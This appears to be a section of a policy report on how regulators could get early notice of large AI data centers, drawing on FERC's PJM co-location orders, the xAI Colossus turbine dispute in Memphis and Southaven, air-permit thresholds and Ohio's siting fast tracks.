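The best-known case began in March 2024, when Talen Energy announced that it was selling a data center campus to Amazon Web Services for about $650 million. The campus is next to the 2,520-megawatt Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which a Talen subsidiary operates. The plant's connection agreement already allowed 300 megawatts of co-located load. *From Rejection To National Rulemaking* (Colwell, 2026) reports that an amended agreement, filed in June 2024, would have raised this to 480 megawatts and cut the plant's rights to sell capacity to the grid by a corresponding amount. If the campus held only AI chips, 480 megawatts would supply about 190,000 of them on the earlier assumptions.

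Talen told FERC that the data center was not a network customer and had no right to transmission service or backup power from the grid. An authority waiting for a load request would therefore never have received one. The size of the load appeared in the generator's agreement, and the planned increase in an amendment. Talen announced the sale three months before the amendment.

FERC rejected the amended agreement on November 1, 2024, on the fairly narrow ground that PJM had not met its "high burden" of showing that the agreement's departures from PJM's standard form were necessary. Some opponents raised the broader objection that the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs to other customers. PJM's independent market monitor called it an "illusion" that a load at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid. Commissioner Mark Christie worried that the agreement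 could set a precedent for many other large customers to leave the transmission system and stop sharing its costs.

Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He thought PJM had dealt with the reliability questions and that a first-of-its-kind arrangement justified unusual terms. He also called the decision a step backward for national security, saying it created obstacles for an industry the country needed.

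In June 2025, Talen announced that it would supply Amazon with 1.9 gigawatts and that the co-located data center would move to a "front-of-the-meter" arrangement, meaning it would take its power through the grid like other customers. That change should bring the campus within reach of a load-request trigger, although this was not the regulators' aim. The 1.9 gigawatts is the amount Talen will supply, and the campus may be larger or smaller.

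### The order of December 18, 2025

FERC opened a wider case on co-location in PJM in February 2025 and decided it unanimously that December. It defined co-located load as customer load that is physically connected to an existing or planned power plant on the plant's side of the point of interconnection. A plant owner who wants to supply such a load must now name the Eligible Customer that will take transmission service for it. That customer chooses among these services:

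- Network service, under which PJM plans to supply the whole load at any time and charges for all of it. In a new interim version, the load can start early if it accepts interruptions until the necessary grid upgrades are finished.
- Firm Contract Demand service, which guarantees a fixed number of megawatts and forbids the customer to take more.
- Non-Firm Contract Demand service, which the customer reserves for an hour to a month at a time when the grid has capacity to spare.

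A data center that plans to take no grid power must still have the non-firm service, at 0 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus could therefore request zero megawatts, and a notice rule with a threshold based on the megawatts requested would miss it. PJM would still need to know the campus's real demand, because FERC ordered charges based on the whole load for regulation, the moment-to-moment balancing of supply and demand, and for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

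The order also dealt with "netting", which lets an electricity supplier subtract a customer's on-site generation from that customer's demand before PJM calculates transmission charges. PJM's netting rules date from 2004, and PJM said they were meant for much smaller loads, such as a warehouse with solar panels. A data center with a large enough generator could net its demand to zero and avoid the charges. If the generator failed, PJM would still have to serve the site, but it wouldn't have counted that demand when planning the grid.

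PJM's transmission owners estimated that a 480-megawatt co-located load in the Chicago area would avoid about $121 million a year in charges if it didn't have to take network service. That is about $250,000 per megawatt a year, well above the extra cost of private power in El Paso but far below the $10 million or more that a megawatt of AI computing can earn.

FERC found that the netting rules were no longer reasonable for large loads and told PJM to set a limit. PJM chose 50 megawatts. Existing users can keep the old rules until December 2028, and customers with certain existing contracts can keep them longer.

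### The rulings of April and June 2026

In April, FERC's *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026) settled how a new plant can connect to the grid if it will supply a data center. The owner may request less grid service than the plant's full output. For example, a 1,000-megawatt plant that will send 900 megawatts to a data center could request service for only 100. The owner may also use spare capacity at an existing plant's connection point, or request provisional service before all the grid upgrades are complete. These options help developers but make filings harder to interpret, because the grid service requested can be a small fraction of the site's generating capacity.

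FERC also rejected PJM's proposed change to the definition of co-located load. PJM wanted to replace the point of interconnection with the "Point of Change in Ownership", where the plant owner's equipment meets the utility's. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, objected that the two sides must agree on that point and have no deadline for doing so. It said one utility had refused to study its project unless Constellation transferred certain equipment, which would have put the data center outside PJM's definition. If a notice rule relied on ownership, the parties could likewise move a site out of the rule by transferring some equipment.

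FERC rejected the change again on June 18, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). It accepted PJM's rule that an application for a new plant must name the Eligible Customer for any co-located load. PJM had also proposed that owners of existing plants start a new study and sign a new agreement, even if they already supplied a data center. FERC said this went too far. It separately required these owners to notify PJM publicly of co-located load, planned or already running, and to name the customer taking service for it.

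FERC also applied the 50-megawatt netting limit to the load, as the first section described, and opened the new services to loads with behind-the-meter generation. PJM wanted to start the services on June 1, 2029, but FERC found PJM's reasons too vague and told it to reconsider. PJM has said it is willing to accept applications sooner, so requests could arrive well before the services start.

### What the filings reveal, and to whom

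| Record | Who can see it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a new plant | PJM and the local transmission owner | The plant, the grid service requested and the Eligible Customer |
| Study of a change to an existing plant | PJM and the local transmission owner | Details of the load, which PJM must specify in its tariff |
| Notice from an existing plant's owner | The public | The added load and the Eligible Customer |
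| Nonstandard connection agreement | FERC and the public | The plant's special terms, including the size of the load at Susquehanna |
| PJM's planned yearly report | The public | For each request for a new service, the zone, peak load, type of load and megawatts requested |

As with ordinary load requests, the Eligible Customer may not be the company that will use the chips. It may be a utility, a power marketer or, as FERC notes, a corporate intermediary created for the purpose. PJM has suggested that connection agreements may need to name the owner of the co-located load and give a contact at the site. This would help an authority more than the Eligible Customer's name, but the owner might be a landlord. The yearly report would identify the type of load but not necessarily the company or the address, and FERC has so far only proposed what the report would contain.

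FERC's December wording for the public notice also doesn't set a deadline or require the number of megawatts. Utilities generally have to file a connection agreement for FERC's approval only if it departs from the standard form, as Susquehanna's did. As PJM adds co-location terms to its standard form, utilities may file fewer of these agreements individually, leaving fewer for the public to see.

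None of these records goes to an authority responsible for AI, and none has to state the number of chips.

### How far a notice rule could rely on them

Generator filings are most useful when the plant already exists and is connected to the grid. The owner can't begin supplying a co-located load until PJM has studied the change and any necessary upgrades, relays and meters are in place. If the load won't take network service, the owner must also give up capacity rights for the part of the plant that will supply the load. An authority can use the cut in those rights as a second way to estimate the load's size. But a plant can also lose capacity rights for other reasons, and the authority may get little warning, because the plant already exists and the developer only has to put up the buildings.

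Notice can come earlier for a new plant that will also sell to the grid, since its owner normally applies to connect it before building it. If the owner hasn't found a customer yet, the application may not mention a data center, and adding one later should be treated as a change to an existing plant. The length of the warning will vary. Colwell reports that queues exceed five years in many places, while PJM has proposed a fast track that would produce signed agreements in about 10 months for up to 10 projects a year.

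These rules apply to owners who have a generator connected to PJM's transmission system or ask to connect one, so they don't cover a new plant that never connects to the grid. FERC has said, and repeated in June, that an owner who doesn't want to name an Eligible Customer may take steps to end the plant's connection and supply the data center "fully islanded from PJM's transmission system". The orders don't require an islanded plant to notify PJM, and they leave decisions about where to build power plants to the states. Meta's Socrates plants in Ohio are inside PJM's territory but have no grid connection, so these orders wouldn't have required a filing about them.

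If an existing plant left the grid, there would at least be a record of its disconnection, though the record might not mention a data center. Nuclear plants are unlikely to disconnect. PJM says that they need grid power to shut down safely and that a nuclear unit can't run as a small independent grid.

Some developers may start off-grid while applying for a grid connection, an approach Colwell suggests for sites in the Mountain West. A generator filing would reveal these sites early if the authority received the application when the developer filed it, rather than after the connection was approved.

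A notice rule for PJM could therefore use generator filings as well as load requests. An authority would need to obtain both sets of records and match them by location, because a search by company name would miss many sites. The authority should count the data center's whole demand, including any part a plant supplies directly. Outside PJM, it can't assume the same records exist, because these orders bind only PJM.

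Even in PJM, generator filings would probably do little to close the gap estimated in the previous section (roughly 10% of new capacity), because most of that gap comes from campuses with no apparent plans to connect their plants to the grid.

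## The xAI sites in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot, started both of its large Memphis data centers on gas turbines. Colossus 1 began running in September 2024. Colossus 2 followed about a year later, with its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The public record for these sites is unusually detailed because the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Southaven turbines and put xAI's emails with regulators into evidence. The NAACP has a case to win, so its legal claims need the other side's answer, but many of its dates come from xAI's own consultant.

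### Colossus 1: a grid request for part of the power

An xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, began leasing the site in southwest Memphis on March 22, 2024, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Musk later said the cluster took 122 days to build, and it was running by about September 1, so work must have started around May 2. xAI announced the project in early June, and mobile generators started arriving that month. By August the site had 16 gas turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts.

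The first public sign of a grid request was a July map from Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility. It showed 8 megawatts available at the site and 150 megawatts planned. xAI later asked for another 150 megawatts.

| Date | Signal | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2024 | Lease begins | 163 days |
| About May 2 | Building work begins | 122 days |
| June 5 | Public announcement | 88 days |
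| June | Mobile generators arrive | 2 to 3 months |
| July | Utility map shows 150 MW planned | 1 to 2 months |
| August | 16 turbines on site | Under a month |
| January 2025 | Air-permit application | None (4 months after) |
| Spring 2025 | Aerial photographs show 35 turbines | None (7 months or more after) |
| July 2025 | Permit for 15 turbines | None (10 months after) |

A grid trigger set at 50 or 75 megawatts would have covered Colossus 1, because xAI requested 150. The utility may have received that request before the map was published. But xAI had no building to connect until late March, so even a request filed on the first day of the lease would have given only 163 days of warning. The map gave two months at most, and xAI had already announced the project before the map came out.

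The map would also have misled an authority about the timing. The chips started two months before the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the Memphis utility, approved the 150 megawatts in November 2024. With 8 megawatts available and the rest still to come, an authority would naturally have concluded that a large cluster couldn't run until the utility had finished its upgrades.

The original grid request also understated the site's size. By the end of March 2025 the site had 35 turbines with a capacity of 421 megawatts, nearly three times the request. Under the first section's assumptions, 150 megawatts of site power would supply about 60,000 chips, and 421 megawatts of turbines, allowing for the usual spares, would supply about 120,000. A campus using both could run about 180,000.

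The air permit covers 15 turbines of a single model, which xAI's consultant has rated at both 13 and 16.5 megawatts. Their total capacity is therefore between 195 and 248 megawatts, roughly half the capacity on the site a few months earlier.

People disagree about whether xAI needed a permit in 2024. The NAACP says neither xAI nor CTC Property applied for one before installing and running the first 16 turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that turbines on site for less than 364 days didn't need one. The dates fit that view, since an exemption that began in June 2024 would have run out in June 2025, and the permit came the next month. They fit equally well with the company building first and applying once neighbors complained. Either way, no permit file existed until four months after the chips started, so a notice rule that relied on permit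 files would have missed the site until then.

### Colossus 2: a power plant in another state

xAI bought the building for its second Memphis data center in March 2025, and the local newspaper reported the purchase on March 7. On May 5, the utility told the public that it had discussed grid options for up to 1.1 gigawatts with xAI but had no final request from the company, as the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) recounts. This was the best early indication of the site's size, and it came from informal talks that a grid trigger would ignore.

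In July, another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, about a mile from the data center. On July 25 an xAI vice president emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plan to build a permanent gas plant there and to run "temporary turbines" until the plant received its permit. The email didn't include the number of turbines, their model or their capacity. The department replied four days later that the temporary turbines needed no permit, and the first three arrived on August 1.

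The department then had to keep asking for details, and the answers kept changing. The consultant expected 16 turbines in mid-August, 17 on September 6, and 18 on September 10. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts all 18 on site by the end of August, which can't be right if the consultant was still announcing the last one in September. The consultant also first gave the 18 turbines a total capacity of 400.5 megawatts and later, using lower ratings for the same machines, 354.

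It isn't clear when the first chips started. Aerial thermal photographs from October 31 show at least nine turbines running, and a few days later the consultant described the first 18 as operating. On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. By then Southaven had 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. Unless the data center had several hundred megawatts from elsewhere, a gigawatt was its planned load, not its actual load. The table below gives lead times to both October 31 and January 17. The true lead time may be shorter, because some turbines could have powered chips before October 31.

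| Date | Signal | Days before October 31, 2025 | Days before January 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2025 | News of the purchase in Memphis | 238 | 316 |
| May 5 | Utility discloses talks about 1.1 GW | 179 | 257 |
| July 25 | xAI emails Mississippi about turbines | 98 | 176 |
| August 1 | First turbines arrive | 91 | 169 |
| August 22 | Application for the permanent plant | 70 | 148 |
| January 16, 2026 | Draft permit opens for public comment | None | 1 |
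| March 11, 2026 | Permit for 41 turbines | None | None |

The state published its draft permit for the permanent plant one day before Musk said the data center was running. Most of the earlier correspondence became public only after opponents requested it under public records law. An authority with access to the state's files could have learned of the turbines about three months before the October photographs. It could have learned the planned size of the permanent plant, 1.2 gigawatts, from meetings that summer or from the application. (The NAACP's notice cites a July version of the application, while its later brief gives August 22.)

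The March permit covers 41 turbines, but none of the 27 already there, which are different models. The 41 have a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts and a limit of about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 unpermitted turbines, with less than half that capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons a year.

xAI kept adding turbines. Satellite images show six more by April 14, which made 33. In June, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57, while the plaintiffs' lawyers counted 59 in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. A notice that was accurate when the first three turbines arrived would have been badly out of date within a month.

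### What the state line changes

xAI's data center is in Tennessee, and its power plant is in Mississippi. The Memphis utility knew about the building and the 1.1 gigawatts that xAI had discussed, while Mississippi's environmental regulator knew about the turbines. Neither had a reason to combine this information for anyone else.

Even if Tennessee and Mississippi had both required notice of data centers with on-site generation, their rules could have missed this project, because the data center is in Tennessee and its turbines are in Mississippi. A national rule could cover it, but only if the rule counted a power plant a mile away, owned by a different company, as part of the data center's site. Wording borrowed from US air law might not do that. For hazardous pollutants, the law groups equipment "within a contiguous area and under common control", and a developer could argue that two properties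 a mile apart are not contiguous.

xAI doesn't seem to have used the border to hide anything from Mississippi. Its vice president wrote to the state as an xAI employee, and the permit application names an xAI official as the person responsible. Someone looking only at property and company records would have had a harder time, since the landowner was MZX Tech, registered in Wyoming with its main office in Texas.

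xAI's data centers are no longer all across the state border from its power plant. In December 2025, Musk announced a third building, Colossus 3, which would bring xAI's training capacity to almost 2 gigawatts. It is in Southaven, 0.8 miles from the turbines. When the NAACP sued in April 2026, xAI hadn't publicly explained how it would power the building. If the same plant serves both Colossus 3 and a data center across the border, an authority can't calculate the size of either one from the number of turbines alone.

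### Whether the Southaven turbines needed permits

If the turbines needed a permit before construction, Mississippi should have received an application listing the number and type of machines before the first one arrived. If they didn't, the state had no duty to collect that information, and the emails it received were a courtesy. The lawsuit is therefore partly about whether air permits could have given notice of Colossus 2.

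xAI's case rests on the state's rules, which exempt "mobile sources" from construction and operating permits. The turbines sit on trailers, and Mississippi's regulator accepted that they were mobile and that xAI intended each of them to stay for less than 12 months. The company had asked before the first turbine arrived and had the answer in writing. It also argues that the NAACP has no standing to sue and that only the executive branch may enforce the Clean Air Act, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), which misnames the company, summarizes a practical argument as well: a sudden loss of power would largely shut down Grok.

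The NAACP answers that a trailer doesn't make a power plant mobile. Mississippi's rules don't define "mobile source", but federal rules limit it to motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines don't move themselves or carry anything, so they could only be nonroad engines, a category that excludes engines that must meet federal standards for stationary equipment. Gas turbines of this size must meet those standards. The smallest ones at Southaven weigh more than 200,000 pounds each, and all of them stand on concrete pads, connected to gas and power lines.

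On the 12-month limit, the NAACP argues that neither federal nor state law exempts temporary plants. Mississippi's rules even provide permits for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily. With such an exemption, a company could replace its turbines every year and never need a permit. The NAACP also argues that a letter from a state agency can't excuse a company from federal law.

In June 2026 the federal government sided with xAI, asking to join the case and end it. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that enforcing the law is the executive's job and that the suit threatens the power supply for AI used in military operations. Judge Debra Brown let the government join on October 19 but held that the Clean Air Act does not let it end the suit alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected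 in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power.

On October 30 the judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She wrote that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected xAI's standing and constitutional arguments. The ruling removes xAI's main legal defense, but it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law or what penalty it should face, and a higher court could still reverse it.

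The permanent plant's permit suggests how much warning a permit for the first turbines would have given. Mississippi took 201 days to approve the plant's application, even though officials wrote to each other about the "rush" to finish it. If xAI had applied for the first turbines on July 25, 2025, and waited as long, they could not have arrived before February 2026. The regulator would have had more than six months' notice, but the public would have had less than two, because the state published the draft permit only 54 days before approving it.

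### A 180-day notice period

If a law had required xAI to notify an authority 180 days before the first AI chips ran at Colossus 1, the notice would have been due on March 5, 2024. That was 17 days before the lease began and 58 days before construction began, so a notice triggered by construction or by a grid request would have come too late to give the full 180 days.

Such a law could still have worked if it also barred xAI from starting the chips until 180 days after the notice. The delay would then have depended on when xAI filed. The last column uses the earlier estimate that each 100 megawatts of IT power earns about $97 million a month, which is only a rough guide to 2024 because it comes from a 2025 rental contract.

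| xAI gives notice | Earliest legal start | Delay | Revenue lost per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lease begins (March 22) | September 18, 2024 | 17 days | $54 million |
| When building work begins (May 2) | October 29, 2024 | 58 days | $185 million |
| When it announces the project (June 5) | December 2, 2024 | 92 days | $294 million |
| When the grid request becomes public (July) | Late December 2024 to late January 2025 | 118 to 148 days | $380 million to $470 million |

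If the law bans a developer from starting before the notice period ends, the developer loses money by filing late, so it has a reason to notify the authority as soon as it controls a site, or earlier. Without the ban, xAI could have filed when construction began, and the authority would have had 122 days, however long a notice period the law required. A company with several possible sites might file a notice for each, which would bring back some of the clutter of the grid queues, though requiring a lease or deed would limit this.

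Colossus 2 would have been easier to cover, because xAI owned the building well before it had power. If the chips started on October 31, 2025, notice would have been due on May 4, the day before the utility said it had no final request. A grid trigger would not yet have required notice, even though xAI had owned the site for about two months and had discussed a load of more than a gigawatt. If the chips started on January 17, 2026 instead, notice would have been due on July 21, four days before xAI wrote to Mississippi. In either case, xAI could have given the location and approximate size, but not the number of turbines, which it was still changing in September.

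The Southaven case also suggests how large a penalty would need to be. The Clean Air Act allows fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On the earlier assumptions, 495 megawatts of turbines support about 283 megawatts of IT power, which would earn about $9 million a day. The maximum daily fine for one violation is 1.4% of that. Even if the court imposed that fine for every day from the arrival of the first turbines to the October 2026 ruling, it would total about $57 million, or roughly six days of revenue.

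A court order to stop the turbines would cost xAI far more, and the NAACP asked for one in May 2026. By then the data center had been running for months, and both the company and the federal government could point to services that would fail without the power. An authority enforcing a notice rule would probably face the same objections if it tried to shut down a running site, and would have a much easier case before the chips were switched on.

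## Air permits and siting approvals as early notice

Gas turbines and engines pollute the air, so a US developer normally needs an air permit before building a site that runs them, even if the site will never connect to the grid. Many states also have to approve the location of a large power plant, a step called siting approval. xAI started both of its sites without an air permit, but other developers have applied before building. An authority that read both kinds of application would find many sites that never make a grid-connection request.

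### What an air permit application discloses

The kind of permit a plant needs depends on its potential to emit, the pollution it could release in a year at full permitted operation. Unless the permit restricts a plant's hours, regulators assume that every generator runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, including the spares. For gas plants the deciding pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The Clean Air Act calls a plant a "major source" above these thresholds:

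- 250 tons a year for most new plants that use only turbines or engines.
- 100 tons a year for large plants that also use their exhaust heat to make steam and generate more power.
- 100 tons or less in areas that fail the federal ozone standard, falling to 10 tons where the air is worst.

A developer whose plant would exceed the threshold needs a major-source construction permit before work begins. Plants with a potential to emit 100 tons also need an operating permit, but the operator can usually apply for that up to a year after startup, so it gives no warning. Carbon monoxide and formaldehyde have their own thresholds, and a plant with hundreds of gas engines may exceed one of those first.

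An application typically gives the site's address, the number, model and output of the generators, and the equipment that will clean their exhaust. Thomas relied heavily on these files for his survey because they often show what a developer is installing when its press releases don't. For example, the permits for the Goodnight campus in Texas list 13 turbines that ProEnergy builds from old Boeing 747 engines and seven from another supplier.

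The megawatts in an application are nameplate capacity. To estimate IT power, an authority would divide them by 1.75, which accounts for the spares and cooling assumed in the first section. A 100-megawatt gas plant therefore suggests about 57 megawatts of computing, or 29,000 chips. The applicant doesn't have to mention chips and may leave out batteries, which emit nothing. Thomas found no permits for batteries at Meta's Socrates plants, although satellite images showed what looked like battery containers beside the generators.

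For a major source, the agency must publish a draft permit, take comments for at least 30 days and offer the chance of a hearing. The application is often a public record from the day the agency receives it, but people have to look for it. In Southaven, the draft came out 147 days after the application.

Lead time is the agency's review time plus any construction that remains afterwards. Crusoe applied for a permit for its Abilene turbines a year before it finished them. But GE Vernova says it can install its trailer-mounted 35-megawatt turbine in 14 days, so an authority that waited for the permit instead of the application might have only a few weeks' notice.

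### A 100-megawatt plant, with and without exhaust treatment

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new emission limits for gas turbines in January 2026. In the rule, EPA (2026) reports that most trailer-mounted turbines come with a guarantee of 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, without any treatment after the turbine. EPA's standard conversion turns this into about 0.092 pounds for each million British thermal units (Btu) of gas. The rule also puts the efficiency of the best small turbine at 35%, which means 9.75 million Btu of gas for each megawatt-hour. For a 100-megawatt plant that runs all year:

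- Gas burned is 100 × 9.75 = 975 million Btu an hour.
- Nitrogen oxides are 975 × 0.092 = about 90 pounds an hour.
- Over 8,760 hours, this comes to about 390 tons.

The usual exhaust treatment, selective catalytic reduction, mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst. It typically removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides, leaving 39 tons. The Southaven figures are close to the results with and without treatment. The permit for xAI's permanent plant works out to 35 tons per 100 megawatts, and the NAACP's estimate for the unpermitted turbines works out to about 340.

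| 100 MW running all year | Nitrogen oxides | Against the 250-ton threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines without exhaust treatment | 390 tons | Major source |
| Turbines with exhaust treatment | 39 tons | Minor source |
| Fuel cells | 3 to 31 tons | Minor source |

On these figures, a plant without exhaust treatment becomes a major source of nitrogen oxides at about 64 megawatts, while a treated plant can reach about 640 megawatts, enough to power roughly 180,000 chips. A developer that installs treatment for good reasons could therefore build a very large AI data center under a less public permit, without needing a major-source permit for nitrogen oxides.

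A minor source still needs some form of state approval. The amount of notice this gives varies because states have what EPA calls "significant flexibility" in designing their approval programs. Some use a "permit by rule", which sets conditions in advance and lets any operator that meets them go ahead, sometimes after a simple registration. EPA suggests that states consider this for temporary turbines.

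The treated plant's 39 tons would make it a major source in an area with a 25-ton threshold, so the same machines would leave a more visible record near a smoggy city than in open country, where many of the largest campuses are.

A developer can also stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on emissions or operating hours, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. The untreated plant could then run for only about 5,600 hours a year. That would not work for a data center that needs the power constantly, but it could suit one that expects a grid connection partway through the year.

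Fuel cells make air permits even less useful as early notice. They make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and Thomas puts their nitrogen oxide emissions at roughly 92% below those of turbines. The table gives a range because the reduction depends on whether the comparison is with treated or untreated turbines. The developers of Project Jupiter in New Mexico switched to fuel cells partly because of public opposition to the turbines they had planned. Air permits may therefore become less informative at the sites that attract the most scrutiny. For now, supply limits how many sites can use fuel cells. Bloom Energy, the leading manufacturer, could make about 1 gigawatt a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 by the end of the year.

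### Temporary turbines and the January 2026 rule

The Southaven lawsuit depended partly on whether trailer-mounted turbines can count as "nonroad engines", whose operators don't need a construction permit. Several news outlets concluded that EPA's January rule had ended this exemption for such turbines. Jacobs wrote in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* that local permits would no longer be enough and that oversight would move to the federal level.

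In its turbine rule, EPA explains that it has always regulated gas turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones. It gives the same reason the NAACP gave in court, that turbines must meet the federal standards for stationary equipment. EPA declined to exempt temporary turbines, partly because an exemption might have left them with no emission limits. But it kept permitting with the states and invited them to simplify their permits for these turbines.

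The rule also excludes portable turbines that qualify as nonroad engines and are certified to meet nonroad emission standards. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* notes that no such standards exist for turbines, so nobody can use the exclusion until EPA writes them. If EPA does, the turbines would no longer count as part of a stationary plant and would be exempt from construction permits, according to the law firm Clark Hill. A notice rule that borrowed the phrase "stationary source" from air law would stop covering these sites at the same time.

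Meanwhile, the rule creates a new category for temporary turbines:

- Each turbine can burn up to 850 million Btu an hour, which is about 87 megawatts of output at 35% efficiency. It doesn't have to be portable.
- It can stay at one location for up to 24 months from the day it starts running. Moving it within the site doesn't restart the clock, and neither does swapping it for another temporary turbine.
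- A turbine that stays longer was never temporary, so the operator may have broken the ordinary standards from the first day.
- The operator must keep proof on site that the turbine meets the 25-part limit and has had a recent enough performance test.

The last condition is the important one for early notice, because paperwork in a filing cabinet at the site doesn't tell an authority anything. The category doesn't remove the need for a construction permit, and state agencies can still consider what happens when dozens of temporary turbines run in one place. But EPA also exempts turbines that aren't major sources from operating permits, and it lets a major source leave temporary emissions out of part of its air quality analysis. A developer with a two-year wait for the grid could run on these machines for the whole wait. (EPA has since found errors in the published text, so anyone quoting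 the rule should use the correction, EPA (2026).)

### Several owners and unfamiliar names

For federal construction permits, equipment counts as one source only if it is on the same or adjacent land, belongs to the same industrial category and is under common control. If two unrelated companies each owned half of the untreated 100-megawatt plant, and regulators accepted that they were separate, each would have the potential to emit 195 tons and neither would be a major source. Four such owners with one 25-megawatt turbine each could each emit just under 100 tons.

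An agency can look past an arrangement like this, and a developer that tried it would risk a lawsuit. But many sites have divided ownership for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, Williams owns the Socrates generators and Meta owns the data center they supply. So an authority can't treat a separate owner as evidence of evasion, and it shouldn't assume that one permit covers the whole campus.

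Developers also split projects into applications filed over time. In New Albany, Ohio, the data center company EdgeConneX has filed for three plants under the PowerConneX name, of 120, 216 and 440 megawatts. The first application alone covered less than a sixth of the campus's planned power supply. Miller (2026), in *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center*, reported in October that one more approval would give the western part of the county its seventh gas plant.

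The Socrates filings listed unfamiliar company names, but when the state approved Socrates South in June 2025, Scioto Post's *State Approves New Natural Gas Power Plant to Serve Data Centers* (2025) identified Will-Power OH as a Williams company and Sidecat as a Meta affiliate. The same applicant then appeared in Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant* (2026), about a 350-megawatt plant beside another data center. Anyone who had kept a list of names from the first case would have had a good idea who was behind the second.

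### Ohio's fast tracks

Ohio law requires a certificate from the Power Siting Board for any power plant that can produce 50 megawatts or more, whether or not it connects to the grid. Because the law counts generating capacity, its threshold corresponds to about 29 megawatts of IT power, or 14,000 chips. It therefore catches smaller data centers than the 50-megawatt load limits in the proposed grid rules would.

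The Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill Number 15*, a 2025 law, gives the board's chair 45 days to check an application and the board another 45 to decide. The application counts as complete if the chair misses the deadline, and as approved if the board does. Thomas describes this as a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, without public notice, a hearing or consultation with local officials. However, the law doesn't limit the process to behind-the-meter plants, and it applies only in "priority investment areas", which are former coal mines and brownfields (disused or underused sites with possible contamination). A local council has to ask the state to designate one.

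Thomas is right that the bill sets aside the statute's usual notice and hearing requirements on this track. But the council's request is a public act that describes the site's boundaries, and it may come months before the application.

The bill's 60-day track could matter more, because any applicant that owns the land for its plant, or leases it for at least 25 years, can use it. The track also sets aside the usual requirements, and approval is automatic if the board doesn't decide in time. Some power suppliers may not qualify. Williams, which has a 10-year contract with Meta, would need to own the land or hold a lease much longer than that contract.

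A Public Utilities Commission of Ohio presentation to state senators lists the tracks and the plants that used them. None of the data center plants listed used either of the new tracks.

| Track | Who qualifies | Time to a decision | Hearing | Data center plants listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any plant of 50 MW or more | Up to 195 days | Yes | Socrates North, PowerConneX 2 |
| Accelerated | Gas plants mostly inside an existing industrial or power plant site | 90 days, or up to 180 if the board suspends the case | Only after a suspension, if the board wants one | Socrates South, PowerConneX 1, Wood County, Hilliard fuel cells |
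| Land control | Applicants that own the site or hold a long lease | 60 days | Not in the statute | None |
| Priority investment area | Former coal mines and brownfields | 45 + 45 days | Not in the statute | None |

Ohio's accelerated track drops the public hearing but keeps the notice. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Accelerated Certificate Applications* requires the applicant for a plant like these to publish a newspaper notice within seven days of filing, giving the plant's type and capacity and including a map. The applicant must also send copies to local officials and write to the neighbors. The board's rules call for a construction schedule and a planned date for starting service, which few other records provide. The applicant must tell the board a week before construction starts and again within a week of finishing.

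The Wood County plant for Meta's Bowling Green data center used this process. McLaughlin (2026), in *Power plant for Meta data center in Wood County fast tracked*, reported that the board approved it without a public hearing. The lack of a hearing hurt residents who wanted to object, but an authority that only wanted to know about the site could have learned its size and location from the application.

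The standard track gives earlier warning because it starts before the application. Luikart and Hernandez (2025) explained to Ohio legislators in *Power Siting Board Certification Process* that the applicant must hold two public meetings near the site before filing, and must write to property owners at least 21 days before each one. Fast-track laws shorten the warning by removing the meetings and speeding up the decision.

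### Wyoming and New Mexico

Wyoming's Industrial Siting Act requires large industrial projects to undergo a review that can take 18 months. According to Thomas, some data center developers avoid the review by building in existing industrial parks, which are exempt. If the exemption works as he describes, an authority would lose the longest advance notice that any of these state processes offers. Anyone writing a rule for Wyoming should confirm the exemption in the act, whose exact terms determine which parks qualify.

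Air permits would still cover the biggest of these projects. Project Jade would include about 1.8 gigawatts of gas turbines, which would emit about 700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year even with exhaust treatment. Its planned 900 megawatts of fuel cells would be much harder to detect from air permit records.

In 2025, New Mexico passed House Bill 93, a law on microgrids, which are small private power systems that can run independently. According to Thomas, the law lets microgrid operators avoid the state's renewable energy requirements. That makes a gas-powered campus easier to build, but it wouldn't by itself remove the need for an air permit.

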